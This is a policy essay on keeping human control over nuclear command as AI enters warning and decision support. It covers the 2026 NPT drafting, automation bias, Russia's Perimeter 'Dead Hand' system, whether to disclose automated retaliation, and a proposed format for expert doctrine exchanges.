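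Mexico had already softened the text to win support. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the draft had become much less ambitious and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it.

### How the wording fell out of the 2026 treaty drafts

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it, and in April and May 2026 they tried again to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. The second revision of the draft outcome called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over these weapons (Elbahtimy 2026, *One Day To Go*). The third revision, which the conference president circulated on 21 May, replaced this with a mention of "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" in a list of topics.

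*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) describes unusually broad support for the original idea. The Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea all endorsed some version of it, and Cambodia stressed that no one should delegate the decision to an automated system. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and it disappeared. The conference then ended without an outcome document, for reasons that had more to do with Iran, so the surviving phrase has no formal standing either.

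Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to leave the question of human responsibility open so they can bargain over it. That is possible, but Russia is the only objector they name, and a month of drafting produced many deletions. Russia said in its report to the same conference that people have a decisive role in its nuclear forces, and the United States had just renewed its promise too. A simpler reading is that these governments are willing to make the statement, but only in their own words.

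The *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) proposes that the five nuclear-weapon states jointly declare that people will keep responsibility for nuclear decisions, including the systems that support them. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, wrote it after three years of talks among experts from those states. Both organisations thought a joint declaration achievable because each state had already said something similar, alone or in a small group. The vote on resolution 80/23 and the 2026 drafts count against that view.

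Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration at their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Korea Times, 2026) describes a promise of talks on reducing nuclear risks, with no timetable, and Trump's remark that he and Xi had agreed AI guardrails were good. Neither that article nor *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) mentions a promise of human control. Even so, since the three leaders could agree that "a nuclear war cannot be won", they could probably agree on the Biden-Xi sentence on human control. They would find it much harder to agree on anything that covers warning and advice.

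### Going through the chain function by function

Governments mostly treat human control as one thing, though the arguments for it differ at each step.

| Function | For keeping it human | Against | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring an attack | People can weigh political context that no sensor records | Time is short, and software already filters the data | Britain, France and the United States promise human involvement; the Future of Life Institute wants a second source beside any AI |
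| Recommending options | A hurried leader may simply take the first option on the list | Software is better at flight times and damage estimates | Nobody strictly; the same states promise involvement |
| Ordering | A mistake is irreversible | A state that expects to lose its leaders may want a fallback | Every state that has made a promise, at least by implication; the General Assembly |
| Authenticating | A forged identity could start or block a launch | Machines compare codes more reliably than people | No state by name; the US Congress comes closest |
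| Transmitting | A program that relays orders might send one nobody gave | Human relays are slow and easy to cut off | No state by name; "executing" arguably includes it |
| Retargeting | A new target makes it a different order | Mobile targets move before people can react | No state by name; a Pentagon definition implies it |
| Cancelling | An enemy could forge a cancellation | An automatic stop could catch a false alarm | The United States, by mentioning the end of nuclear use |

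A state could not truthfully declare that identifying an attack is strictly human-only, because software already filters the radar data that officers see. It could more honestly promise that an officer will judge whether any alarm raised by software is real. The Future of Life Institute adds that where probabilistic AI detects threats, officers should have another source to compare it with. That would preserve a separate check, like the ground radars of 1983, whatever happens to the satellites' software.

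Nobody seriously proposes a ban on software that helps prepare advice. The Future of Life Institute would allow AI as a support tool but not as a replacement for judgement. It also points out that even if every state kept AI away from launch, the staff who brief a leader would use it to gather their material quickly. A leader could then hear a machine's recommendation from a human adviser and never learn where it came from. Requiring staff to tell the leader which parts of their advice came from software would do more good than a ban.

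States agree most on reserving the order to use nuclear weapons for humans, and a secure state gives up less by promising this than by promising to keep any other function human-only. A state gives up more if it fears losing its leaders in a first strike, which is the fear that motivated systems such as Perimeter.

Machines already do much of the authentication, and do it well because they only have to check whether codes match exactly. The risk comes from replacing that check with a learned model's estimate, for example of whether a voice belongs to the president. A promise that no launch will depend on such an estimate would address this risk better than a promise that a person will check the codes.

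Requiring a person to relay launch orders at every station would make retaliation less certain, which could push a state towards launching early. The Future of Life Institute instead proposes an air gap, with no connection between the launch command and the systems for warning and decision support. It would be hard to confirm that the gap exists. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, American nuclear command has over 200 components, so even the United States might struggle to rule out a connection through one of them.

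Retargeting gets the least attention and may deserve more. None of the statements in the table mentions targets. China relies on mobile launchers that the United States might not be able to find, and the Future of Life Institute warns that AI-assisted surveillance could undermine that protection. Software that redirected missiles as the launchers moved would make a disarming strike look more practical, so China would have good reason to ask about it.

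The American wording that requires a person in the loop for decisions to "terminate" nuclear use could cause trouble. The drafters probably meant ending a nuclear war, but taken literally, the wording might also forbid software from halting a launch sequence after detecting that the warning was false. Whether that would be harmful depends on timing. Before anyone has given an order, an automatic alert that two sensors disagree has little downside and could prevent a catastrophe. Once an order has been given, an enemy who could forge an automatic stop could disarm the state without firing. It therefore makes sense to let software flag a warning as doubtful at any time but to let only a person cancel an order.

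### Why a true promise can reassure no one

Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a person is "in the loop" when a weapon system requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the machine, but the machine can act without their approval. Both phrases describe a person's role in the process, but not what that person can see, how long they have, or what happens to an officer who refuses.

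Two governments could both truthfully announce that a human is in the loop, and a rival could not tell from the announcements how many false alarms each system lets through. Suppose software in each state produces 100 false alarms, and an officer must review each one. In the first state, officers examine the radar and satellite evidence separately and reject 95 of the alarms, so 5 get through. In the second, they see only a score on a screen, with a superior waiting on the line, and reject 20, so 80 get through.

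The Federation of American Scientists describes how a system with a human "in the loop" can become one with a human "on the loop." Automation bias leads people to defer to the software, so a person who formally makes the decision ends up only watching the machine make it. This can happen without any change to the rules or the code.

There is little evidence on how often automation bias would occur in a warning centre. The Federation argues mainly from generative AI, whose fluent output people may trust too much, and reports no trial with warning crews. The Future of Life Institute refers to evidence that users over-trust AI systems but doesn't describe it. In the Institute for Security and Technology's table-top exercise, players instead trusted human advisers more than machines. Petrov, too, distrusted a system that was new to him. Trust may depend mainly on familiarity, since a crew that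 has worked for ten years with software that never raised a false alarm has had no practice at overruling it. If so, automation bias would be worst with the most reliable software, and exercises with newcomers would underestimate it.

The Federation recommends testing AI together with its operators in conditions close to real use, when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. Commanders could insert false tracks into routine drills and count how many the crews reject. The count should stay secret because it would show an enemy how easy the crews are to fool. But a government could tell a rival that it runs such drills and what happens to a crew that fails.

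Because of these weaknesses, the Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient" in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. The association has also suggested that nuclear-armed states negotiate a binding declaration on effective human control, together with practices for reducing AI risks.

Any such declaration would need to define human control. Jiang asks for a shared account of "meaningful human control", but Russia opposes using the phrase in international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define it. Russia raises the same objection to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" and to "context-appropriate human control". The objection has some merit, but the usual remedy is to agree on a definition. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks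 among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice.

Diplomats working on conventional weapons won't supply a definition soon either. *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (Africanews, 2026) reports that talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a promise of further discussion within two years. A definition written for conventional weapons might not suit nuclear weapons anyway. Switzerland complained that resolution 80/23 ignored what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. The hard question on a battlefield is often whether a machine can recognise a legitimate target, while in nuclear command it is more often whether the attack that seems to justify a launch is real.

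### A model declaration and a warning tool to try it on

The following draft is only an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

1. "Software" means any computer program, whether people wrote its rules or it learned them from data.
2. Only a person whom our law authorises may decide to use nuclear weapons, and no software can create a launch order.
3. We do not treat a warning as an attack until an officer has confirmed it from two independent kinds of sensor, before seeing any software's estimate of how likely an attack is.
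4. Software may compare options, but an officer who recommends one must be able to justify it without citing the software.
5. Software may not change a target that a person has approved or cancel an order that a person has given.
6. If any of these statements is about to become untrue, we will tell the other signatories first.

Suppose state B installs a tool that fuses satellite and radar data and displays the likelihood that B is under attack as a single number. Under the Biden-Xi sentence the tool raises no problem, because it doesn't decide to use nuclear weapons. Under the 2022 American wording, "informing" brings the tool within the promise, but "critical" lets B argue that it isn't important enough to count. Even if it does count, B may keep the promise by having an officer read the number and press a button. Under resolution 80/23 the argument would be about "initiate". If a score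 above 90% automatically summoned the leader to a conference, lawyers could disagree about whether the tool had initiated a decision or only placed a call.

In the model declaration, the third sentence decides the case:

- "Before" stops the number from influencing the officer's reading of the sensors.
- "Independent" means that the tool can't serve as one of the two confirmations, because it has already mixed the satellite and radar data together. B would have to keep separate displays.
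- "Treat" covers automatic consequences, so B would break its word if a high score raised the alert level of its bombers by itself.
- "How likely an attack is" leaves older software alone. Programs that clean up radar returns don't estimate the likelihood of an attack, so B needn't pretend that its officers see raw data.

So B could keep the tool as a third opinion that appears after the officer has reached a judgement.

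The difference between detecting a missile and detecting an attack also matters, because the estimated probability of an attack depends on how likely one seemed before any sensor reported anything. Suppose the tool detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 10,000. If its designers assume a one-in-a-million chance of attack on a given day, an alarm means the probability of an attack is about 1%. If they assume one in a thousand, as they might in a crisis, the same alarm means it is about 91%.

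| Assumed chance of attack that day | Chance of a true alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Likelihood of attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00000099 | 0.0001 | About 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00099 | 0.0001 | About 91% |

Whoever chooses the starting assumption has therefore done much of the judging, perhaps months earlier and far from the warning centre. Petrov made his own assumption, that a real first strike would not begin with five missiles. Officers can still make this judgement when a tool reports only that an object looks like a missile, but a reported likelihood of attack already includes someone else's assumption. This is why the draft restricts estimates of attack but not the recognition of missiles.

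The third sentence requires confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor, which takes some of the few available minutes, and a state with only one kind could not truthfully sign. Outsiders cannot check compliance by satellite, but they can ask about it. In a private briefing, officers from B could explain what they look at before the score appears and who may overrule them, without naming any sites.

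The second sentence is weaker than it looks, since "a person whom our law authorises" could be a president or a junior officer in a bunker with predelegated authority. The draft leaves this open because a demand to name the person would probably end the negotiation.

### How declarations go wrong

Declarations of this kind tend to fail in a few ways:

- States use the same words for different practices. The American "critical" and the Chinese "relevant" leave each government to decide which systems its promise covers, and neither has published a list. "AI" causes the same trouble. Mennesson and Harjani exclude pre-programmed rules from it, and under their definition a state could promise to keep AI out of a function and still leave that function to rule-based software.
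- The promise covers the launch decision and skips warning and advice, where armed forces are most likely to use AI. This is true of the Biden-Xi sentence and of India's latest statement. A government that wants to reassure a rival about a specific fear could name the function it concerns, even if it leaves out the others.
- Leaders make a promise personally and their successors say nothing about it. The Trump administration renewed the general American position in 2026, but the joint sentence with China still rests on what Biden affirmed in 2024.
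- Nobody has to report a change. None of the statements in the table commits its government to tell anyone when practice changes, so a declaration that was accurate in 2022 could be false by 2026 without anyone having lied.

Regular question sessions would help with the last problem. According to Elbahtimy, the final-week draft at the 2026 treaty conference would have given each of the five nuclear-weapon states its own session on its national report at future review conferences. UN officials would have collected questions from other members in advance. A delegate could then have asked Washington why the phrase "all actions critical to" had gone, or asked Moscow what a decisive role involves. The five had been reluctant to accept such sessions, and the proposal lapsed when the conference ended without a document.

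## Deciding how much to say about automated retaliation

States that promise human control assume that someone will be alive to exercise it, but automated retaliation systems are meant for use after an attack has killed a state's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Green and Long describe a choice between revealing a capability and hiding it, which is especially hard for a state with such a system. The only well-known system of this kind is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built and Russia still operates.

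### How Perimeter reportedly works

Soviet leaders from Leonid Brezhnev's time onwards feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, according to *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, the journalist David Hoffman's summary of his book *The Dead Hand*. An attack could also cut the lines that carried launch orders. In August 1974 the Soviet government ordered the Yuzhnoye design bureau to develop a "command missile", according to missilery.info, a website on Soviet missiles. In flight, it would use a powerful radio transmitter to send launch orders to other missiles across the country.

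*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) gives the clearest account of the full sequence. Its main source was Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped build the system during a thirty-year career in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff.

1. A high official switches the system on in a crisis. Until then it is mostly dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
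3. If they register one, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If the links work and between 15 minutes and an hour pass without further signs of attack, it shuts down, because officials who could order retaliation are presumably alive.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. If that person decides to launch, command missiles leave their hardened silos and radio orders to whatever weapons have survived.

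Soviet forces rehearsed the end of this sequence on 13 November 1984. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) reports that American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart and took them for an ordinary test. Blair, a former American launch officer, learned from Russians who had designed and operated the system that the first was a command missile. It relayed a launch order from space to an SS-18 in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka. The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but it doesn't show whether a person or a machine would have decided to use it, because the General Staff had activated the system for the exercise.

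### Who decides to launch

Blair described a system that could form a launch order by itself once its sensors registered explosions and a break in communications. Other insiders contradict him, and two of them also contradict each other. In an interview for the Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described the system as working and said that nobody needed to push a button. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist who said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines and colleagues that the high command had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

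*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book on Russian forces edited by Pavel Podvig, describes an early plan that would have launched the command rockets automatically unless someone sent a stop order in time. The planners later dropped it, partly because they feared they might be unable to stop the countdown.

| Account | What the machinery does by itself | What people do |
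|---|---|---|
| Blair | Detects explosions and lost links, forms the launch order and sends it | The General Staff activates it, and a small team carries out "mechanical procedures" |
| Korobushin | Everything, once it is on | Switch it on in a crisis |
| Surikov | No automatic trigger, because the high command turned it down | Not described |
| Yarynich, through Thompson | Checks the sensors and links, then transfers authority | Switch it on, and decide in the bunker whether to launch |
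| The chapter in Podvig's book | Relays the order and can launch silo missiles without their crews | Order the launch from a central or reserve command centre |

Much of the confusion comes from the word "automatic", which can refer to the decision or to what follows it. In most of these accounts, other missiles can launch without their local crews once the command missiles are flying. The accounts differ on whether anyone can stop the process before then. Blair and Yarynich may even have had the same bunker in mind, since a diagram would look much the same whether it showed a technician who must turn a key or an officer who may refuse to.

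The evidence suggests that the system the Soviet Union deployed left the decision to humans. Surikov had little reason to invent the failure of his own design, and Yarynich had worked on the system. Hoffman's book also distinguishes a fully automatic design from the version the Soviets built, in which a small crew decides. Only Korobushin's account disagrees, and the record of his interview comes from notes, not a recording, so it may have lost a qualification.

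But these sources are less independent than they seem. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, there is almost no information about the Russian command system, and much of what the chapter does report comes from Blair and Yarynich. None of these sources shows how the system decides today. Even Yarynich wasn't sure whether the bunker still had a button or now had a key.

### What Moscow has confirmed

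Russian officials have confirmed little about Perimeter beyond its existence. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a newspaper that the system existed and was on combat duty, according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) by Leonid Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher who once served in the Soviet air force. Ryabikhin adds that the defence ministry's website dates the system's introduction to 1986.

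Russia has also been replacing the command missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists a division at Yurya as recently upgraded to the Sirena-M, which uses the design of a modern intercontinental missile but carries a launch-code transmitter instead of warheads. Podvig's website, Russian strategic nuclear forces, noted a reported Sirena-M test in June 2022 and the deployment of new command missiles at Yurya that August. So Russia is still maintaining the relay, but there is no comparable public evidence about the sensors, the bunker or the rules its crew follows.

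Ryabikhin also repeats an unconfirmed claim that artificial intelligence software is at the centre of Perimeter. That could mean a learned model or the chain of if/then checks that Yarynich described, which programmers could have written in the 1980s. Moscow could say which in one sentence without revealing what the software checks.

### The case for telling a rival

An enemy that attacks a state's leaders hopes that forces without orders won't fire. If the enemy knows that the orders will go out anyway, killing the leaders gains it little and removes the people who could agree to stop the war. This reasoning mattered to Moscow in 1983, when the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the Central Committee's defence department, told Hines and colleagues that the Pershing IIs could only have been meant for the leadership in Moscow, because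 they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

In Stanley Kubrick's film, Dr. Strangelove complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it. Perimeter had the same problem for most of the 1980s. George Shultz, who was secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. Perimeter could not have deterred leaders in Washington who didn't know it existed.

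Disclosing an automated retaliation system might also reassure a rival. Yarynich said that Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. After the United States deployed Pershing missiles in Europe, planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch Perimeter on and wait to see whether anything exploded, since an explosion is much easier to confirm than a distant launch. An American president who knew this would have had less reason to fear that a false alarm would lead Moscow to fire.

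Korobushin's account weakens this argument. He said that Soviet missiles in silos could be ready in 60 seconds and that a launch order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. He presented this as proof that the Soviet Union was preparing to launch on warning. Perimeter may have allowed Soviet leaders to wait, but they had also spent billions of roubles on the ability to launch without waiting. An American who learned about Perimeter would still have had to guess which system those leaders would trust in a crisis.

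The United States did tell Moscow about its own arrangement, a command aircraft kept in the air for three decades that could order a launch if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. Thompson considers the disclosure stabilising. But when Korobushin was asked why Soviet officials had feared an attack in the early 1980s, he listed American flying command posts alongside new missiles and warheads. He also said that the Soviet Union developed a similar but better system in 1977. This is one officer's recollection, but it suggests that disclosure can convince a rival that a state is able to retaliate without convincing it that the state would *only* retaliate.

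### The case for leaving it vague

An attacker can learn a lot from a short description of a retaliation system. Blair's newspaper article mentions a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow, an activating message from the General Staff, a buried low-frequency antenna and command rockets up to 600 miles away. An attacker who believed the article could try to block the message, destroy the bunker or jam the rockets. A third party that wanted two other states to fight might look for ways to imitate the conditions that trigger a launch.

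Vagueness may also provide much of the deterrence without these risks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker considering a strike on a rival's leadership expects a 30% chance of massive retaliation if the rival has no automated system and a 90% chance if it has one.

| Attacker's belief that the system exists | Chance of retaliation it expects |
|---|---|
| 10%, if the secret is well kept | 36% |
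| 50%, if there are rumours | 60% |
| 95%, if the government has confirmed it | 87% |

The first result is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90%, and the others are calculated the same way. An attacker who would accept at most a 20% risk of retaliation would be deterred in every row. One who would accept up to 50% would strike if the secret were well kept but not if there were rumours. Official confirmation changes the decision only for an attacker prepared to accept more than 60%. Hardly any leader would accept that risk in calm times, but one who believes an attack is coming anyway might, because holding back would not seem safe either.

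The example also shows how vagueness differs from secrecy, since a government that is vague needs its rival to suspect something. When Blair published his findings in 1993, some American intelligence officials doubted them, but the former CIA director Robert Gates thought it unwise to rule the system out, as the Roanoke Times (1993) reported in a reprint from the *New York Times*. A policy of vagueness would aim to produce uncertainty like Gates's, but the Soviet government had not planned to create it, and it arose only because Russians had talked to Blair.

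The table also leaves out the risk that a suspicious rival may imagine something worse than the real system. *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, a policy memo from the academic network PONARS Eurasia, found little, if any, hard evidence for the suspicion that a dead-hand system could launch missiles on warning alone. If the suspicion were true, a Norwegian research rocket that set off a Russian alarm in 1995 might nearly have started a nuclear war. By Yarynich's account, Perimeter waits for explosions on home soil, so a rocket at sea could not have triggered it.

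### Why the Soviet Union kept quiet

Thompson gives two reasons for Soviet secrecy. The military feared the Americans would learn how to disable the system. Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, also said the system's main purpose was to restrain the Soviet side. If retaliation was certain, no Soviet commander would feel he had to fire first or lose the chance.

The second reason explains why Moscow could accept keeping Perimeter secret, but not why it wanted to, since the system could have calmed Soviet generals and deterred American ones at the same time. Fear of sabotage, which CANOPY WING would have justified, explains more of the secrecy, and habit probably explains some of it. The military didn't even tell the chief Soviet arms negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, so he couldn't have offered Washington any reassurance about the system.

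It is uncertain how far Perimeter restrained anyone. Surikov told Hines that the basic Soviet position was to strike first, because informed leaders doubted their forces could survive an attack and respond effectively. If he was right, the leaders Perimeter was supposed to calm did not trust it. Korobushin, however, insisted that nobody on his side could have started a nuclear war.

### Medvedev's remark in 2025

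In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, was trading insults with Donald Trump over Trump's deadline for ending the war in Ukraine. On 31 July he wrote on Telegram that Trump should remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, teasingly describing it as nonexistent. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions" in case the statements were more than talk. He didn't say whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. A few days later the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, played this down, noting that American submarines were always on duty, and urged care with nuclear rhetoric.

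Taken literally, the threat made little sense, because Perimeter is for retaliation after a nuclear attack and nobody had proposed one. Medvedev could use the name as a general threat of annihilation because no Russian official had publicly described what the system does and doesn't do. The system's nickname also makes it useful as a threat. When Thompson's article appeared, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) observed that the article's title might cause more alarm than the system's safeguards justified.

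An official description would have made Medvedev's remark less meaningful, though it might not have changed Trump's answer, which was mostly a response to the tone. Outsiders cannot tell whether any submarine moved, since submarine positions are secret. But the exchange shows how a vague reference can fail as a signal, because Medvedev conveyed nothing new about Russian forces and Trump replied with an announcement about American ones.

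### The American proposal and predelegation

In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed a "dead hand" of its own. They feared that hypersonic and cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order. They proposed an artificial intelligence system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance.

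Despite the name, the American system differs from Perimeter, which by most accounts waits for nuclear explosions and for silence from the leadership. The American system would have had to act on warning, while the president was still alive, so a false alarm like the one Petrov faced in 1983 would have been far more dangerous than with Perimeter.

Luke O'Brien replied on the same site that the idea "should remain a dead issue". Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, also rejected it that September, saying nuclear command was the one area where he would pause before using AI. His answer had some value as a disclosure because it showed rivals that a senior officer in charge of military AI didn't want such a system. The case for an American system was also weaker than the case for Perimeter had been, because American submarines already provide a secure second strike.

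Predelegation also addresses the fear of losing the leadership, but it relies on people. Blair wrote that American commanders had held authority to retaliate from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and presumably still did in 1993. They could use it under conditions resembling Perimeter's, when they had lost contact with national authorities and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. A commander can notice when the evidence is inconsistent, but giving authority to more people creates more chances for someone to use it wrongly.

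The contrast between American reliance on people and Soviet reliance on machines is easy to exaggerate. If Yarynich was right, Perimeter is also a kind of predelegation, in which sensors check the conditions before an officer receives authority. The chapter in Podvig's book describes a similar rule for Russian command centres. They can launch with their own codes if the supreme commander has authorised it beforehand, they have lost contact with the commander, and sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on Russian territory.

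Predelegation is also easier to disclose. Each new British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The public knows the letters exist but not what they say. So an attacker knows that killing the cabinet might not prevent retaliation, but learns nothing that would help prevent it. This works well for Britain because Britain keeps a submarine at sea. A state whose missiles are mostly in silos would have to reveal more about how its orders would survive.

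### Statements between silence and full disclosure

A state with an automated retaliation system could confirm some facts about it and withhold the rest.

| What the state confirms | What a rival learns | What the statement leaves open or gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists | Killing the leaders may not prevent retaliation | How it decides, and whether a false alarm could set it off |
| It responds to explosions on home soil, not to warnings | A faulty radar or satellite cannot start it | Gives an attacker a hint about which sensors to fool |
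| A person must act before it launches | A technical fault alone cannot cause a launch | What that person sees, and whether they may refuse |
| It is off in peacetime | An accident on an ordinary day cannot cause a launch | Tells an attacker that a surprise strike might find it off |

Russia has made the first statement. The second would address the worry about research rockets and would reveal little, because several former insiders have already described the sensors.

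The third statement sounds the most reassuring, but like other human-control declarations, it can be true even when a person plays only a small part. Ryabikhin's account of Russian early warning gives an example. The system's designers once planned a visual channel through which operators could judge for themselves whether missiles were coming, but later removed it, arguing that highly qualified professionals had written the algorithm. Operators can still argue that an automatic warning is wrong. The statement might also weaken deterrence slightly, because people can refuse to launch. When Thompson asked Yarynich whether he would have pushed the button, Yarynich could not say.

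Korobushin told his American interviewer in 1992 that the system was off in peacetime, but an official promise to that effect would create a different problem, because it would raise the question of what happens in a crisis. The system can deter an attack only if the rival knows it is on, yet announcing this could look like preparation for war. The chapter in Podvig's book makes the same point about raising the readiness of Russian forces generally. If the state says nothing, its rival has to assume that the system is on during every crisis, which is when an accident would be most dangerous.

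In a private briefing, officers could explain what happens if the person in the bunker does nothing. Under the early Soviet plan, the command rockets would have launched unless someone stopped them, whereas by Yarynich's account nothing launches until someone acts. An officer could say which rule applies without naming a site, a sensor or a frequency. A rival could not check the answer, so it would also be worth asking how crews train for a false alarm and who can switch the system off once it is on. Washington could likewise say whether any commander with delegated authority who loses contact with the president must launch, may launch or must wait.

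## Exchanging doctrine and holding expert talks

In a doctrine exchange, officials from rival states describe when they might use nuclear weapons and how they would reach the decision, then question one another. A government could use such an exchange to tell a rival whether a person must authorize retaliation. The five nuclear-weapon states have held talks of this kind for years, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a separate dialogue about AI. There is no public evidence that either channel has dealt with automation inside nuclear command.

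### How an exchange on automation would run

No government has published a plan for expert talks on AI in nuclear forces, so this design is only a suggestion. States A and B would meet for two days a year. Each would send about six people: a senior official who can speak for the government, an officer who has worked shifts in a warning centre, an engineer who has tested the warning software, someone from the staff that briefs the leader in a crisis, a lawyer, and an interpreter who knows the technical vocabulary. Diplomats couldn't hold the talks alone because they may not know what systems their own country has. The chief Soviet arms negotiator, for example, knew nothing of Perimeter and could have denied its existence in good faith.

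1. Months ahead, the two sides agree on a list of questions that both will answer. They also agree on subjects that neither will raise, such as sites, frequencies and codes, so that silence about those subjects carries no meaning.
2. Each side writes its answers at home and has its security officials clear them. The answers will be duller for it, but nobody has to improvise in front of a rival.
3. The first morning goes to vocabulary. The delegations write down what each means by "AI", "approve" and "decision", and where they differ they record both meanings.
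4. Each side presents its answers and takes follow-up questions. "I don't know" is an acceptable reply if a written answer follows within 60 days.
5. On the second day both sides work through an invented crisis in a third country, whose satellites report five missiles while its radars see nothing. Each side explains what its own crews would do, minute by minute.
6. The delegations sign a confidential record of the answers. They publish a short note with the date, the ranks of those present, the subjects, any agreed definitions and the date of the next meeting.

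The signed record matters because without it the two sides may disagree about what each proposed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), CNN reported on 6 October that China had suggested reciprocal visits to Chinese and American nuclear weapons laboratories. Three days later, senior Chinese officials denied it. A record would not have stopped the leak, but it would have shown both governments which account was true.

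### A sample question list

Most official discussion so far has gone no further than promising to keep a human in the loop. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argue that states should also discuss how much control people need to keep and which uses of AI should be off limits. The ten questions in the table are meant to start that discussion.

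| Question for both sides | What a rival could check for itself |
|---|---|
| 1. Which warning tasks use software that learned from data, and which use written rules? | American contracts and budget papers give clues, Russian and Chinese ones far fewer |
| 2. Do officers see evidence from two kinds of sensor before they see any software's estimate? | Whether the state has both satellites and radars, but not what its officers see first |
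| 3. Who, by rank, must approve each step between an alarm and a launch order? | Much of the American chain, from law and Senate testimony; elsewhere, mostly what retired officers have said |
| 4. If nobody acts, does the process stop or continue? | Very little, since even a test launch shows only that the relay works |
| 5. How many minutes would the leader have, and what could lengthen them? | The upper limit, because the rival knows how long its own missiles take to arrive |
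| 6. Who tests the software, and can they keep it out of service? | Published audits in the United States, and little elsewhere |
| 7. Do drills include false alarms, and what happens to a crew that believes one? | Perhaps that a drill took place, but not how the crew did |
| 8. What do crews fall back on when software fails or sensors disagree? | Some old cases, such as the alarms of 1979 and 1983 |
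| 9. What was the last serious false alarm, and what changed afterwards? | Quite a lot, because the rival knows it did not attack and knows what it launched that day |
| 10. Which of last year's answers are no longer true? | The signed record, and anything its intelligence services have noticed since |

The fifth question concerns a little-noticed promise. Su and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper in which Britain, France and the United States promised human control also committed them to procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" to gather information. None of the three has said how much time is sufficient.

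The answers that would reassure a rival most are also the hardest to check. For example, a state has almost no way to find out whether a rival's launch process stops when nobody acts. Checking would also be easier for Russian and Chinese officials, who could compare many American answers with public documents. American officials would hear more that was new to them but could confirm less of it.

Even so, several connected questions are better than one. Suppose B is hiding an automated launch path, and A has a 20% chance of being able to check any given answer. If A asks only whether the path exists, B has to tell one lie, and A has an 80% chance of missing it. If A asks the full list, B has to lie about who approves an order, what happens if nobody acts, who tested the path and what crews do when it fails. A's chance of catching at least one of these lies is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. This assumes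 that A's chances of checking each answer are independent, which is optimistic. If A has no sources inside B's command system, it may be unable to check any of the four.

### The P5 process

Since 2010, the P5 process among China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States has consisted of informal discussions, sometimes between deputy ministers and sometimes between technical experts. The Arms Control Association notes that the sessions have been infrequent and have never brought together heads of state, and that many experts consider the format inadequate.

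The latest session took place in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, alongside a UN disarmament committee. It was meant to improve the five governments' understanding of one another's doctrines and postures. The public knows about it only because several diplomats spoke anonymously to the association's magazine. When the magazine published its report, none of the governments had said what the session covered or whether it achieved anything.

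France chairs the process. In April its foreign minister said the five would be urged this year to discuss reducing strategic risks, halting the production of bomb material, bringing the test-ban treaty into force, and holding talks on strategic stability. He did not list AI, although it would fit under strategic risks.

Nuclear testing seems to have taken up much of the attention instead. On 8 October, the same week as the private session, US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw used a public UN event to repeat the accusation that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test in 2020. Diplomats called his presentation "confrontational". It would have given any Chinese official who had answered questions candidly that week a reason to regret doing so.

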